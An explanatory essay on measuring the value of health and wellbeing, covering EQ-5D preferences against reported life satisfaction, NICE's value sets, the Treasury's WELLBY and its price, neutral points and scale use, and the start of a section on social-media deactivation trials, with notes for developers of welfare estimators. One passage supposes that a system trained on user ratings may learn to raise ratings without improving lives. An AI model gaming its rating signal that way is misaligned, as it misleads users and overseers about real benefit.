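In *Valuing Health*, Dolan and Metcalfe (2012) compared preferences like these with weights derived from reported wellbeing. According to *Are preferences over health states informed?* (Karimi, Brazier and Paisley, 2017), Dolan and Metcalfe found that anxiety or depression was associated with about ten times as much loss of wellbeing as mobility problems.

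To derive such weights, researchers ask people about their health and, separately, about their wellbeing. They then use regression to estimate how much lower wellbeing is among people with each health problem. Respondents don't have to imagine an illness or judge how much it matters.

Dolan (2011), in *Using Happiness to Value Health*, reports figures from a survey of 1,173 Americans, who rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 6 and how strongly they had experienced ten feelings, such as happiness, calm, worry and tiredness, the day before. Dolan subtracted the average negative feeling from the average positive one and rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the change associated with a middle-level problem in each dimension. The wellbeing figures adjust for income, age, employment and other characteristics.

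| Problem | Public's time trade-off | Life satisfaction | Yesterday's feelings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobility | −0.069 | −0.016 | −0.002 |
| Self-care | −0.104 | +0.021 | −0.033 |
| Usual activities | −0.036 | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Pain or discomfort | −0.123 | −0.021 | −0.047 |
| Anxiety or depression | −0.071 | −0.134 | −0.182 |

The columns have different units, so values can be compared only within a column. The loss of life satisfaction is about eight times as large for anxiety or depression as for trouble walking. The estimate for mobility is uncertain, but even the largest loss in its 95% confidence interval, 0.047, is only about a third of the loss for anxiety or depression. There is little evidence about the worst level of mobility, because only about four people in the survey were confined to bed. Their adjusted life satisfaction was higher than that of people who could walk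 without problems, almost certainly by chance.

The preferences in the table are British and the wellbeing reports American, but British reports show a similar pattern. About 19,000 people in a household panel rated their life satisfaction and completed another health questionnaire in 1999, 2004 or both. Dolan compared each person's answers across the two years and found that the worst level of mental health lowered life satisfaction by 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst physical functioning by 0.091 and the worst pain by 0.048. By contrast, members of the public who were asked what risk of death they would accept to avoid each problem had given pain the largest deduction (0.167), followed by mental health (0.128) and physical functioning (0.111).

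Dolan explains this in terms of attention. People who imagine walking with a cane picture themselves thinking about the cane, but people who use one soon think mostly about other things. People adapt much less to anxiety and depression because these conditions keep drawing their attention.

*EQ-5D and Subjective Well-Being* (Rand-Hendriksen and Augestad, 2013) raises an objection to the comparison, which is that the anxiety and depression item overlaps with the measure of wellbeing. The ten feelings in the American survey included "worried" and "depressed", so people were partly answering the same question twice. Life satisfaction overlaps less, but low mood probably still affects how people rate their lives.

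The regression may also attribute to depression some harm that began with a physical problem. Suppose that losing mobility lowers life satisfaction by 0.016 directly and makes half the people affected moderately depressed. The total harm is then 0.016 + 0.5 × 0.134 = 0.083, about five times the figure in the table. Dolan accepts that physical problems can lower life satisfaction by worsening mental health, and wants researchers to measure physical and mental health more often than once a year. So the data are good evidence that the public underrates depression, but 0.016 is probably too low an estimate of the harm from a condition that stops someone from walking.

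### Is the description at fault?

Four of the five EQ-5D items are about physical health. People who value a health state from such a description may judge it sensibly and still miss its effect on wellbeing, because the description doesn't mention things like loneliness or a loss of energy.

In *Subjective Wellbeing versus Utility* (2014), Richardson, Chen and colleagues tested this idea with 8,022 people in six countries, most of whom had one of seven chronic conditions, such as diabetes, cancer or depression. They first used a regression to measure how much lower wellbeing was in each disease group than among healthy people, then added people's scores from a health questionnaire. If the scores fully reflect the lost wellbeing, knowing that someone has diabetes should no longer help to predict low wellbeing.

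Each questionnaire was tested 21 times, once for each combination of seven diseases and three measures of wellbeing. The EQ-5D accounted for the loss of wellbeing in 3 tests. The AQoL-8D, in which 25 of the 35 items are psychological or social, accounted for it in 20. Both questionnaires use people's preferences to convert answers into scores, so Richardson and colleagues conclude that preferences can reflect wellbeing if the description of health covers what wellbeing depends on. Four of the AQoL-8D's items are about happiness, which helped it match reported wellbeing. In several tests it also predicted a larger loss than people reported.

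Karimi and colleagues checked whether the public misjudges how health states affect people's lives. They asked 62 people in and around Sheffield to rate six health states from 0 to 100 for their effects on five parts of life: activities, enjoyment, independence, relationships and being a burden on others. They estimated the same effects from the answers of 8,022 people in Richardson and colleagues' survey, and compared the two rankings of the six states.

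The rankings disagreed on 8 of the 75 pairs. But in 40 of the 75, one state is at least as good as the other in every dimension, so those pairs are hard to get wrong. The public got 23% of the other 35 wrong. For all five parts of life, they expected moderate trouble walking to be worse than moderate trouble with usual activities, but the survey showed the opposite.

Two of the other errors came from comparing two severe health states. One person has severe anxiety or depression, moderate pain and moderate trouble with usual activities. Another can barely walk or wash, can't do their usual activities and is in extreme pain, but is only moderately anxious or depressed. The public expected the second person to enjoy life less and have worse relationships, but the survey implied the opposite. Few people in the survey had such severe physical problems, so this comparison relies on extrapolation.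 The public didn't always underestimate the effects of poor mental health, and in one comparison they exaggerated how much anxiety and pain reduce independence.

The 62 people weren't representative, and the researchers couldn't test whether the differences were due to chance. Still, the public's average ranking of the six states was the same for all five parts of life, while the ranking from the survey changed from one part to the next. People seem to have formed one general impression of how bad each state was and used it to answer every question. Crowd workers who label scenarios may well do the same.

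### Sick but satisfied

If people misjudge an illness because they don't know how it feels to live with, telling them should change their answers. In *Sick but satisfied*, Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013) asked 645 people in Britain to choose between five years with a serious health problem (being unable to walk, extreme pain or extreme depression) and three years in full health. Each description also included high or low satisfaction with life or health, or a statement that the person had "learnt to live" with the condition. Someone who prefers the three healthy years values a year with the illness at less than 3/5, or 0.6, of a healthy year.

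| Health problem | Added information | Chose three healthy years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unable to walk | High life satisfaction | 53% |
| Unable to walk | High health satisfaction | 57% |
| Unable to walk | Learnt to live with it | 58% |
| Unable to walk | Low health satisfaction | 86% |
| Extreme pain | High life satisfaction | 71% |
| Extreme pain | Learnt to live with it | 72% |
| Extreme pain | High health satisfaction | 73% |
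| Extreme pain | Low health satisfaction | 90% |
| Extreme depression | High health satisfaction | 71% |
| Extreme depression | Learnt to live with it | 71% |

The researchers also compared these choices with ones that included no such information. For pain, adding low satisfaction made no significant difference, presumably because people had already assumed it. Adding high satisfaction, or saying that the person had learnt to live with the pain, made people much more willing to choose the longer life. For being unable to walk, "learnt to live" had no significant effect, so people may have already expected to get used to it. When people rate an illness from its label alone, their rating therefore includes a guess about adaptation, and that guess differs between illnesses.

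Many people chose three years in full health over five years of illness, even when they knew their life satisfaction would be high during the illness. Suppose full health meant a life satisfaction of 10 every year and "high" satisfaction meant 8. Counting death as 0, the three healthy years would total 30 points and the five years of illness 40. Anyone who wanted the highest total would choose the five years, but 53% of people rejected them when the illness meant being unable to walk, and 71% when it meant extreme pain. Perhaps people didn't believe that anyone could be in extreme pain and satisfied, or perhaps they cared about something besides satisfaction.

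### The case for preferences

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) provides better evidence that people care about things other than wellbeing. Participants read pairs of options and said which they would choose and which would give them greater wellbeing. In one pair, a job paying $80,000 a year leaves time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while a job paying $140,000 has unusual hours and allows less sleep.

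People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. But there were systematic exceptions, which Benjamin and colleagues could partly explain by people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness. In these cases, people said they would choose the option that they themselves expected to make them less happy, so the exceptions weren't caused by people mispredicting their feelings.

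A wider measure of wellbeing could include some of these goods. Surveys already ask people whether what they do is worthwhile, and the answers might reflect purpose. They would be less likely to reflect what a parent gives up for a child's happiness, because that benefit goes to the child.

Another objection is that people adapt to deprivation. Someone who has been poor or ill for years may stop hoping for anything better and report being content. A health service that gave priority to people with low wellbeing would then neglect her because she had learnt to put up with her situation. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar criticism of relying on what people want, since deprived people may also stop wanting what they can't have. The problem therefore affects patients' preferences as well as their reported wellbeing. Members of the public who have never had the illness haven't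 adapted to it, and Dolan suspects that this is why many economists prefer to ask them.

Dolan replies that the objection ignores the people who don't adapt. With a fixed budget, extra money for patients who feel fine leaves less for patients with depression who are still suffering. This is a good reply when someone has stopped thinking about their cane but less convincing when someone has given up, and a wellbeing rating can't distinguish the two cases. A rating also misses some of what an illness takes away. The dialysis patients whose mood was close to that of healthy people still spent about nine hours a week on a machine.

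Adaptation can also distort answers to the EQ-5D health questionnaire. Dolan gives the example of a person with mild arthritis who reports "some problems walking about", later loses both legs, learns to walk on artificial ones and gives the same answer. The questionnaire would record no change in mobility, however carefully the public had valued each level.

### What official bodies use

NICE still relies on imagined health states. Its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) requires weights based on the preferences of a representative sample of the British public, expressed through choices. One justification, which Dolan describes without fully accepting, is that public healthcare works like insurance, with people who might fall ill saying in advance what they would want it to cover.

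*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that since 27 August 2026 NICE has used a version of the questionnaire with five levels per dimension and 3,125 possible states. The new values come from *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 1,200 adults. NICE made the change because the old preferences dated from the early 1990s and the methods for collecting and modelling preferences have improved since.

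Compared with the old weights, anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for less. This brings the public's values somewhat closer to the wellbeing data. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* warns that changes in the questionnaire and interview method may have contributed, so the shift doesn't show that people have become better at imagining depression.

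New weights can change decisions a great deal. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 NICE decisions. The cost per QALY fell by 11% on average for cancer drugs, which mainly extend life. It rose by 61% for non-cancer drugs that improve quality of life without extending life.

This happened because the new values are mostly higher and closer together. Suppose a drug for a skin disease raises the value of a patient's health from 0.50 to 0.70 under the old weights. Under the new weights, the same drug raises the value of the same patient's health from 0.65 to 0.775. Its benefit falls from 0.20 to 0.125 QALYs a year, so a cost of £20,000 per QALY becomes £32,000. An extra year of life with the untreated disease, however, becomes worth 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.50.

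Sweden's guidelines instead recommend weights from people who value the health they actually have, according to *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states*. About 45,000 people valued their own current health, using time trade-off among other methods. Anxiety or depression had the largest effect on the values, and nearly every other problem counted for less than in the British study of imagined states. This method keeps death as the zero point and replaces an imagined illness with a real one. But people who are ill still have to imagine full health, and the dialysis patients overestimated how good their mood would be if they had never been ill.

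### Which labels to use

A developer can test an existing welfare estimator by having it score the same person in full health, with some trouble walking, and with moderate depression. If the two conditions lower the score about equally, the estimates match the public's preferences from the 1990s, and if depression lowers it several times more, they match patients' reported wellbeing. A model trained on pleasantness rankings could produce either result, but its raters were imagining illnesses, just as the British public was.

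Patients' own reports are better labels than the public's guesses for predicting how people with an illness feel. The descriptions paired with those labels should cover mood, energy and relationships as well as physical symptoms. Otherwise the estimator, like the EQ-5D, won't be able to distinguish a patient who is coping from one who isn't, even with better labels.

Reported wellbeing can't show how much a longer life is worth, however, because it provides no value for being dead. Dolan suggests treating the bottom of the wellbeing scale as equal to death, since few people choose it (1.5% of answers in the British panel). This would let an estimator add up wellbeing over a lifetime, but it assumes that no state is worse than death. In the time trade-off, people do rate some states as worse than death. The worst state in the new British values is −0.567, as ISPOR reports in *A United Kingdom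 Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*.

The right labels also depend on whose decision it is. Dolan argues for wellbeing data only for dividing public money, and thinks preferences have much more legitimacy when people make decisions for themselves. A program that helps a health service choose between treatments for arthritis and depression has good reason to use reported wellbeing. A chatbot advising one patient about knee surgery should tell her how satisfied people tend to be with and without the operation. But if she knows this and still cares more about being able to walk to her daughter's house, the chatbot shouldn't overrule her with a wellbeing score.

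## The WELLBY: how the British Treasury turns life satisfaction into a unit of value

One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. It covers anything that changes how people rate their own lives, from loneliness to flooding, whereas QALYs cover only health. The Treasury values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so that officials can compare a gain in wellbeing with the cost of achieving it.

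### From survey answers to pounds

For a policy that affects everyone equally, the formula is

WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction × people × years

If the effect fades or differs between people, analysts add up each person's change in each year. In The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a briefing for a workshop of researchers and funders, the general formula is

ΔW = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵗ (LSᵢₜ − LS⁰ᵢₜ)

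where LSᵢₜ is person i's life satisfaction in year t with the policy and LS⁰ᵢₜ is what it would have been without it. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 and gives later years less weight.

Researchers at the London School of Economics developed the WELLBY, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*. What Works Wellbeing (2020), a British research centre, traced the reasoning to classical utilitarianism: everyone counts equally, and so does every point on the life satisfaction scale. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) added the unit to the Green Book, the manual that departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. A 2022 government strategy document used the WELLBY to estimate that raising the least satisfied quarter of places to the national average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion.

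The official value of a WELLBY is still £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) defines the WELLBY and refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for the latest figure. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she pointed to the 2021 version and offered a meeting with a minister, but didn't commit to an update.

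Analysts do have to convert the figure to the prices of the year they are working in:

value in year t = £13,000 × (price level in t / price level in 2019) × (GDP per person in t / GDP per person in 2019)^1.3

The exponent reflects the assumption that an extra pound matters less as people get richer, so it takes more pounds to match the same gain in satisfaction. *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?* (Bahl, 2025) gives the result for 2024 as £15,920.

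Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job-support programme and a lottery admits 1,000 of them. Over the next two years, those admitted rate their lives at 6.9 on average and the others at 6.7. The effect is 0.2 points, so the programme has produced 0.2 × 1,000 × 2 = 400 WELLBYs. In 2024 prices, the 200 WELLBYs from the first year are worth £3.18 million. The Treasury discounts future wellbeing by 1.5% a year, so the 200 from the second year are worth £3.14 million and the total is £6.32 million. If the programme cost £4 million, it was worth the money, even at the low end of the price range for a WELLBY, where the total is £4.9 million.

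The survey result is a bigger source of uncertainty than the price. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the 0.2 is about 0.2, so the benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than £12 million.

The Treasury puts the most confidence in randomised trials and natural experiments, and almost none in very small trials of trivial things. It also warns against using life satisfaction to value one extra trip to the cinema; bigger changes in people's circumstances are more suitable. In one example from its guidance, becoming unemployed lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, a loss valued at £5,980 a year on top of the lost wages.

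### Where the £13,000 comes from

*Wellbeing discussion paper* (MacLennan and Stead, 2021) explains how the government arrived at the price. The low end comes from the QALY, which the Treasury valued at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and MacLennan and Stead assume that a life at 1 is as bad as being dead. A year in full health is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs, and each WELLBY is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023.

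The high end comes from a study of income, in which the economist Daniel Fujiwara had 282 people make ten choices each. He used the choices to estimate the effect of income on life satisfaction. On the 0 to 10 scale, the result was

life satisfaction = constant + 1.96 × ln(income)

By this formula, a 1% rise in income adds about 0.0196 points. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, 1% is about £307, and dividing that by 0.0196 gives roughly £15,650 per point. The Treasury rounded the two figures to £10,000 and £16,000 and took the midpoint.

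Both figures depend on what people say they would pay or choose, since the value of a QALY also comes from willingness-to-pay surveys. The number of WELLBYs is an estimate from people's reports about their own lives, but the price reflects what Kahneman and colleagues call decision utility.

A price based on experience could be much higher. In a Swedish study of lottery winners, money had a much smaller effect on life satisfaction, with a coefficient of 0.35 to 0.50 instead of 1.96. According to MacLennan and Stead, the lower coefficient would make a WELLBY worth around £80,000, more than the government's value for a year in full health. They rejected such figures mainly to stay consistent with values already in use. They also argued that the study covered only large wins, and that losing money probably affects people more than gaining it.

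This is a reasonable choice for a government that has to compare hospitals with roads, but it means the £13,000 is partly a convention. Using NICE's threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY instead, divided by the same 7 points, would give only £3,600 to £5,000 per WELLBY. The price doesn't matter to a program that compares ways of spending a fixed budget on people's wellbeing, because it can count WELLBYs without converting them into money.

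### A unit that a program can add up

Scores from a model trained on pleasantness rankings have no fixed unit, and they usually describe one person in one situation. A WELLBY has a size, a duration and a number of people. Here are three invented options that cost the same:

| Option | Gain per person | People | Years | WELLBYs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapting one disabled person's home | 1.5 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
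| Debt advice | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | 20 |
| A walking group | 0.1 | 100 | 3 | 30 |

Crowd workers who ranked the three from the point of view of one affected person would probably put the adapted home first and the walking group last, but the totals give the opposite order. To calculate the totals, a welfare estimator would have to predict how many points each person gains and for how long, including how quickly people adapt.

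MacLennan and Stead point out that a constant value per point has the advantage that analysts can assess several policies in any order and get the same total. If two policies together raise someone from 5 to 7, they are worth 2 WELLBYs whichever analysts assess first.

The 2026 Green Book notes that wellbeing values rest on evidence from past experience, "not predictions". A welfare estimator produces predictions even if it is trained on data from experience, so its developers would have to show that it estimates known effects correctly before anyone used its WELLBYs to choose between options. They could add the effects listed in the Treasury's guidance to the life-event test based on the German panel.

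### Is the step from 2 to 3 worth the step from 7 to 8?

The Treasury assumes that it is. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* that this involves two questions. People might experience the two steps as equal increases in satisfaction and still think that helping someone at 2 matters more.

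To find out what the public thinks, Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 British adults how important it is to raise someone by one point from different starting levels. They fixed the importance of the step from 2 to 3 at 100, and people moved a slider between 0 and 100 for each later step. The median answers were:

| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
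| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Such weights can change which policy ranks higher. In Layard and Oparina's example, one policy raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The first produces 1,000 WELLBYs and the second 1,500. With the public's weights, the first scores 100,000 and the second 75,000.

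Layard and Oparina summarise the answers with the formula

S = (1 / (1 − α)) × Σ Uᵢ^(1−α)

where S is social welfare, Uᵢ is the life satisfaction of person i, and α is the aversion to inequality. If α is 0, the formula simply adds up everyone's satisfaction, as the WELLBY does. As α grows, improvements for the least satisfied count for more and more. The median estimate was 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's scores.

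The survey has weaknesses. Of the respondents, 21% said the questions made no sense at all, and their answers implied an α of about −0.1. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61. Layard and Oparina infer that the public's true aversion to inequality may be higher than 0.48. But the slider stopped at 100, so nobody could rate a later step above the step from 2 to 3, and careless answers could only make the later steps look less important. This might have exaggerated the gap between the first step and the others, though it doesn't explain why the answers kept falling from 83 to 49.

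Cooper and colleagues instead presented gambles to 300 British adults. In one kind, people imagined choosing between a policy that gives everyone the same life and one that makes some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would also affect them, but not whether they would gain or lose. The researchers lowered the risk of the bad outcome from 1 in 2 to as little as 1 in a million until people accepted the unequal policy. In gambles that didn't involve death, 87% of people were averse to inequality, and the median person treated a step down as about four times as important as a step up. Political views made no detectable difference.

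These answers imply much steeper weights. Layard and Oparina calculate that if raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and 13 based on the gambles, but more than 50 based on their own survey. Part of the gap may come from people overestimating small risks. Cooper and colleagues first found that Britain's actual spread of life satisfaction, which averages 7.45, was only as good as everyone being at a level between 5.7 and 7.0. After they corrected for how people typically perceive small risks, the range rose to about 6.7 to 7.2.

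Both studies suggest that most people would give extra weight to those who are badly off, but their estimates of how much differ. The Treasury keeps the weights equal because this is transparent and easy to apply, and it leaves concern for people with low wellbeing to other parts of the appraisal. It does allow analysts to weight money by income. Under the 2026 Green Book's formula, an extra pound for households with half the median income can count about 2.5 times (2^1.3) as much as one for households at the median.

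A developer doesn't need to settle this before training a model. The model can predict changes in life satisfaction, and its users can then apply weights and see whether the best option changes. If the developer built the weights into the training labels, users couldn't do this, because they couldn't tell whether a high score reflected a large gain or a badly off recipient.

### Where does a life stop being worth living?

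WELLBYs count changes in life satisfaction, so the scale's zero point cancels out when a policy only affects people who would be alive anyway. It doesn't cancel out when a policy saves lives, because each extra year of life adds the person's life satisfaction minus the neutral point, the level at which living is no better for them than being dead.

Suppose a mosquito net saves a child who then lives for 40 years with an average life satisfaction of 5. The net produces 200 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, and 40 × (5 − 2) = 120 if it is 2. If the neutral point is 5.3, the total is −12, and under a program that maximised WELLBYs, the child's survival would count as a loss.

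The Unjournal's briefing includes estimates of the neutral point gathered by Samuel Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute, among them these:

| What researchers asked about | Respondents | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79 in Britain | 1.26 |
| Trading years of life for quality of life | 75 in Britain | 2.00 |
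| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and Britain | 2.39 |
| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128 in Britain | 5.30 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably in Britain | 6.05 |

(The briefing's creators wrote it with the help of AI and ask readers to check its figures.) The highest estimates seem to measure something different from the others, since someone can be more dissatisfied than satisfied and still be very glad to be alive. Without them, the range is about 0.5 to 2.5, but most of the samples are small and people may find it hard to imagine living at 1 or 2.

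The Treasury's assumed neutral point of 1 is a compromise. The economists Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel had proposed 2, but MacLennan and Stead considered this too high because far more people rate their lives at 2 or below than take their own lives. This is weak evidence, since people may go on living for their children's sake or because they hope things will improve. A neutral point of 2 would raise the low-end price of a WELLBY from £10,023 to £11,693 (£70,158 / 6).

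A program that used WELLBYs to decide whose life to save would put people who are already worse off last, wherever the neutral point was set. If the neutral point is 2, an extra year is worth 6 WELLBYs for someone whose life satisfaction is 8 but only 3 for someone at 5. The Green Book avoids this problem by valuing life and health at averages for the whole population, and it says that these values aren't meant for emergencies or rescues. A developer could likewise use predicted life satisfaction to compare improvements in people's lives but never to rank the people themselves.

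### Relabelling the scale

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection. A survey shows that someone who answers 7 is more satisfied than someone who answers 6, but not by how much. Researchers could replace the answers with any other numbers in the same order, and the new averages might rank groups differently.

Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another town half the people answer 4 and half answer 7. The first town has the higher average answer, 6 against 5.5. But if an answer of 7 actually means a satisfaction of 10, while answers of 4 and 6 mean a satisfaction of 4 and 6, then the second town has the higher average satisfaction, 7 against 6.

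Comparisons of policies can reverse in the same way. Suppose one policy raises people from 2 to 4 and another raises people from 8 to 9. On the usual scale, the first adds twice as much wellbeing per person. If true wellbeing is the square of the answer, the first adds 16 − 4 = 12 and the second adds 81 − 64 = 17.

The mathematics is correct, so the dispute is about which relabellings are plausible. According to The Unjournal's briefing, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used panel surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia in a 2022 study, and found that a single number for someone's feelings predicted moving house, leaving a partner, quitting a job and going to hospital better than income, employment, education and similar facts combined. The relationships were also close to straight lines. If the step from 8 to 9 were many times larger than the step from 2 to 3, we would expect it to have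 a much larger effect on whether people leave. This isn't proof, because people's readiness to leave a partner may not rise in proportion to their unhappiness.

How people use the scale also provides evidence. Layard and Oparina point out that people's answers vary between repeated surveys by about as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which suggests equal steps. They also cite Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), who found in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* that people give similar answers on a continuous scale and on a numbered one. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used response times to study the feelings behind the numbers. Someone who says 7 immediately is probably further from the border with 6 or 8 than someone who hesitates. Their results broadly supported the usual assumptions but contradicted them in some cases.

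Extreme relabellings therefore look unlikely, but modest ones remain possible. They are a problem only when someone adds up or averages the scores. *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Oparina and colleagues, avoids the problem by predicting people's answers without making claims about the feelings behind them. A developer whose estimator adds up WELLBYs can't avoid it, but can test how fragile a result is by recalculating the totals with the square and the square root of each score. If the same option has the highest total each time, unequal steps between scores probably don't matter for that decision.

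### Do people use the numbers alike?

Even if the steps are equal for each person, they may not be equal between people. The Unjournal's briefing describes the differences with the formula

wellbeing = a + b × answer

where a and b can vary from person to person. A difference in a means that someone gives higher or lower numbers for the same wellbeing. This cancels out when researchers measure changes. A difference in b doesn't cancel. If b is 0.5 for one person and 1.5 for another, a gain of 2 points means a gain in wellbeing of 1 for the first person and 3 for the second.

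A randomised trial balances these differences between its two groups, so they don't bias the estimated effect within the trial. They can still distort a comparison between a therapy trial in Uganda and a cash trial in Kenya. Randomisation also doesn't help if the treatment changes how people answer. Therapy might teach people to judge their lives more kindly, and the extra points would then reflect both a better life and a more lenient standard.

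Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes in 2004 as a way to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. People rate themselves and several fictional people whose situations are the same in every interview. In King's best-known example, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the fictional people, the order reversed.

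The vignettes that Cooper and colleagues used describe five people's work, relationships and fitness. Person B has a good job, sees friends and family fairly often and enjoys sport, while Person C finds work a little dull and wishes for closer relationships. The median ratings were 8 for B and 6 for C. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate their own lives at 7. Anna gives B an 8 and C a 6, so she places herself halfway between them. Ben gives B a 7 and C a 4, so he considers himself as satisfied as B. If researchers use the median ratings as a common scale, Anna stays at 7 and Ben moves up to 8.

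This method uses ratings of hypothetical people, the kind of judgment behind ETHICS, to correct people's reports about their own lives. It can work even if everyone misjudges how B feels, as long as they all do so in the same way. It goes wrong when some people know more about the situation than others.

The dialysis study shows how badly correcting scores with vignettes can go wrong. Given the same description of life on dialysis, patients expected a mood about one point higher than healthy people did. If researchers treated that description as a vignette, they would conclude that patients use the scale that much more generously. They would then lower the patients' measured mood from 0.70 to about −0.3, replacing the patients' own reports with healthy people's mistaken expectations. Vignettes should therefore describe situations that everyone being compared understands about equally well.

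Calibration questions avoid some of this problem. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked about 3,350 online workers questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, such as how dark a shape is. If one person rates a grey circle at 40 out of 100 and another rates the same circle at 60, the difference is probably due to how they use numbers. The workers' ratings differed substantially, in ways related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for these differences changed the results of some standard analyses of wellbeing but not others. However, someone's habits when rating shades of grey may not carry over to how they rate their life.

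A developer who collects new survey data for an estimator could add a few questions of both kinds. These would take a minute or two to answer and would show whether groups that seem to differ in wellbeing also differ in how they use the scale.

### Therapy, cash and mosquito nets

Charity evaluators already make decisions that depend on these assumptions. Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* ranks 27 charities and programmes by WELLBYs produced per $1,000. StrongMinds, which treats depression through group therapy in several African countries, produces 40.4, about five times as many as cash transfers to poor households. A campaign against lead in cosmetics in Ghana ranks highest, at 105.4, and some programmes in rich countries produce less than 1.

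GiveWell, another charity evaluator, disputed the institute's earlier figures for StrongMinds in 2023. The Unjournal's briefing lists four of GiveWell's concerns. Most trials of therapy measure symptoms of depression, so evaluators have to convert the results into life satisfaction. They also have to guess how long the effect lasts, because many trials end after a few months. Participants may report an improvement to please the researchers, and trials with disappointing results may never be published.

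These concerns apply even if life satisfaction is the right goal. They apply just as much to a machine that estimates WELLBYs from trials, because a wrong conversion from symptoms to satisfaction would distort every score for mental health. For cash, researchers have measured life satisfaction directly. In Kenya, recipients' life satisfaction was about 0.17 standard deviations higher after nine months and 0.08 higher after about three years, so treating the initial effect as permanent would overestimate the benefit of cash.

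Comparing therapy with mosquito nets also requires choosing a neutral point, because nets mainly save lives. David Reinstein of The Unjournal considers the assumption of equal steps the least plausible and most important one behind such comparisons. For nets, the neutral point could matter even more, since moving it from 0 to 2 cuts the estimated benefit of saving someone whose life satisfaction would be 5 by 40%.

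### A version for children

The life satisfaction question isn't suitable for children under 10, who make up about 11% of Britain's population. *The C-WELLBY* (Parkes, 2025) proposes a child version of the unit. Surveys suggest that children aged 10 and over give stable and valid answers to the question, so Parkes recommends using ordinary WELLBYs for them at the usual £15,920.

For younger children, Bahl describes a method in which researchers find a measure that reliably predicts a child's wellbeing, such as reported happiness or an assessment of behaviour, and then convert changes in it into points of life satisfaction. One C-WELLBY would have the same value as an adult's WELLBY. For infants and pre-school children, measures of health may be the only option.

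The conversion makes the C-WELLBY a simple welfare estimator, because it turns information about a child into a life satisfaction score that the child never gave. Researchers can check the conversion on 12-year-olds by comparing the converted scores with the children's own answers, but they have to assume that it also holds for six-year-olds.

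## Social media and chatbots judged by their users' reported wellbeing

Researchers can measure how a deployed system affects people by randomly changing who uses it and then asking all the participants how they feel. They have done this with social media and, more recently, with chatbots. Companies can also use such answers to train a system to produce whatever users rate highly, but the system may then learn to raise the ratings without making anyone's life better.

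### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Compared with a control group, those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing.

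Two of the same researchers then helped run a much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone knew they were in a study about leaving social media, so any urge to tell the researchers what they wanted to hear should have been similar in both groups.

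Before and after, people said how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, from never (0) to all of the time (4). The researchers combined the answers into an index of emotional state. Some people in the $150 group logged back in, which dilutes the difference between the groups, so the researchers in effect calculated

effect of leaving = difference in emotional state / share by which the offer reduced use

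For Facebook, the offer improved the index by about 0.052 standard deviations and reduced use by 87%, so leaving completely would improve the index by about 0.052/0.87 = 0.060 standard deviations.

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional state index | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Happier | +0.064 | +0.044 |
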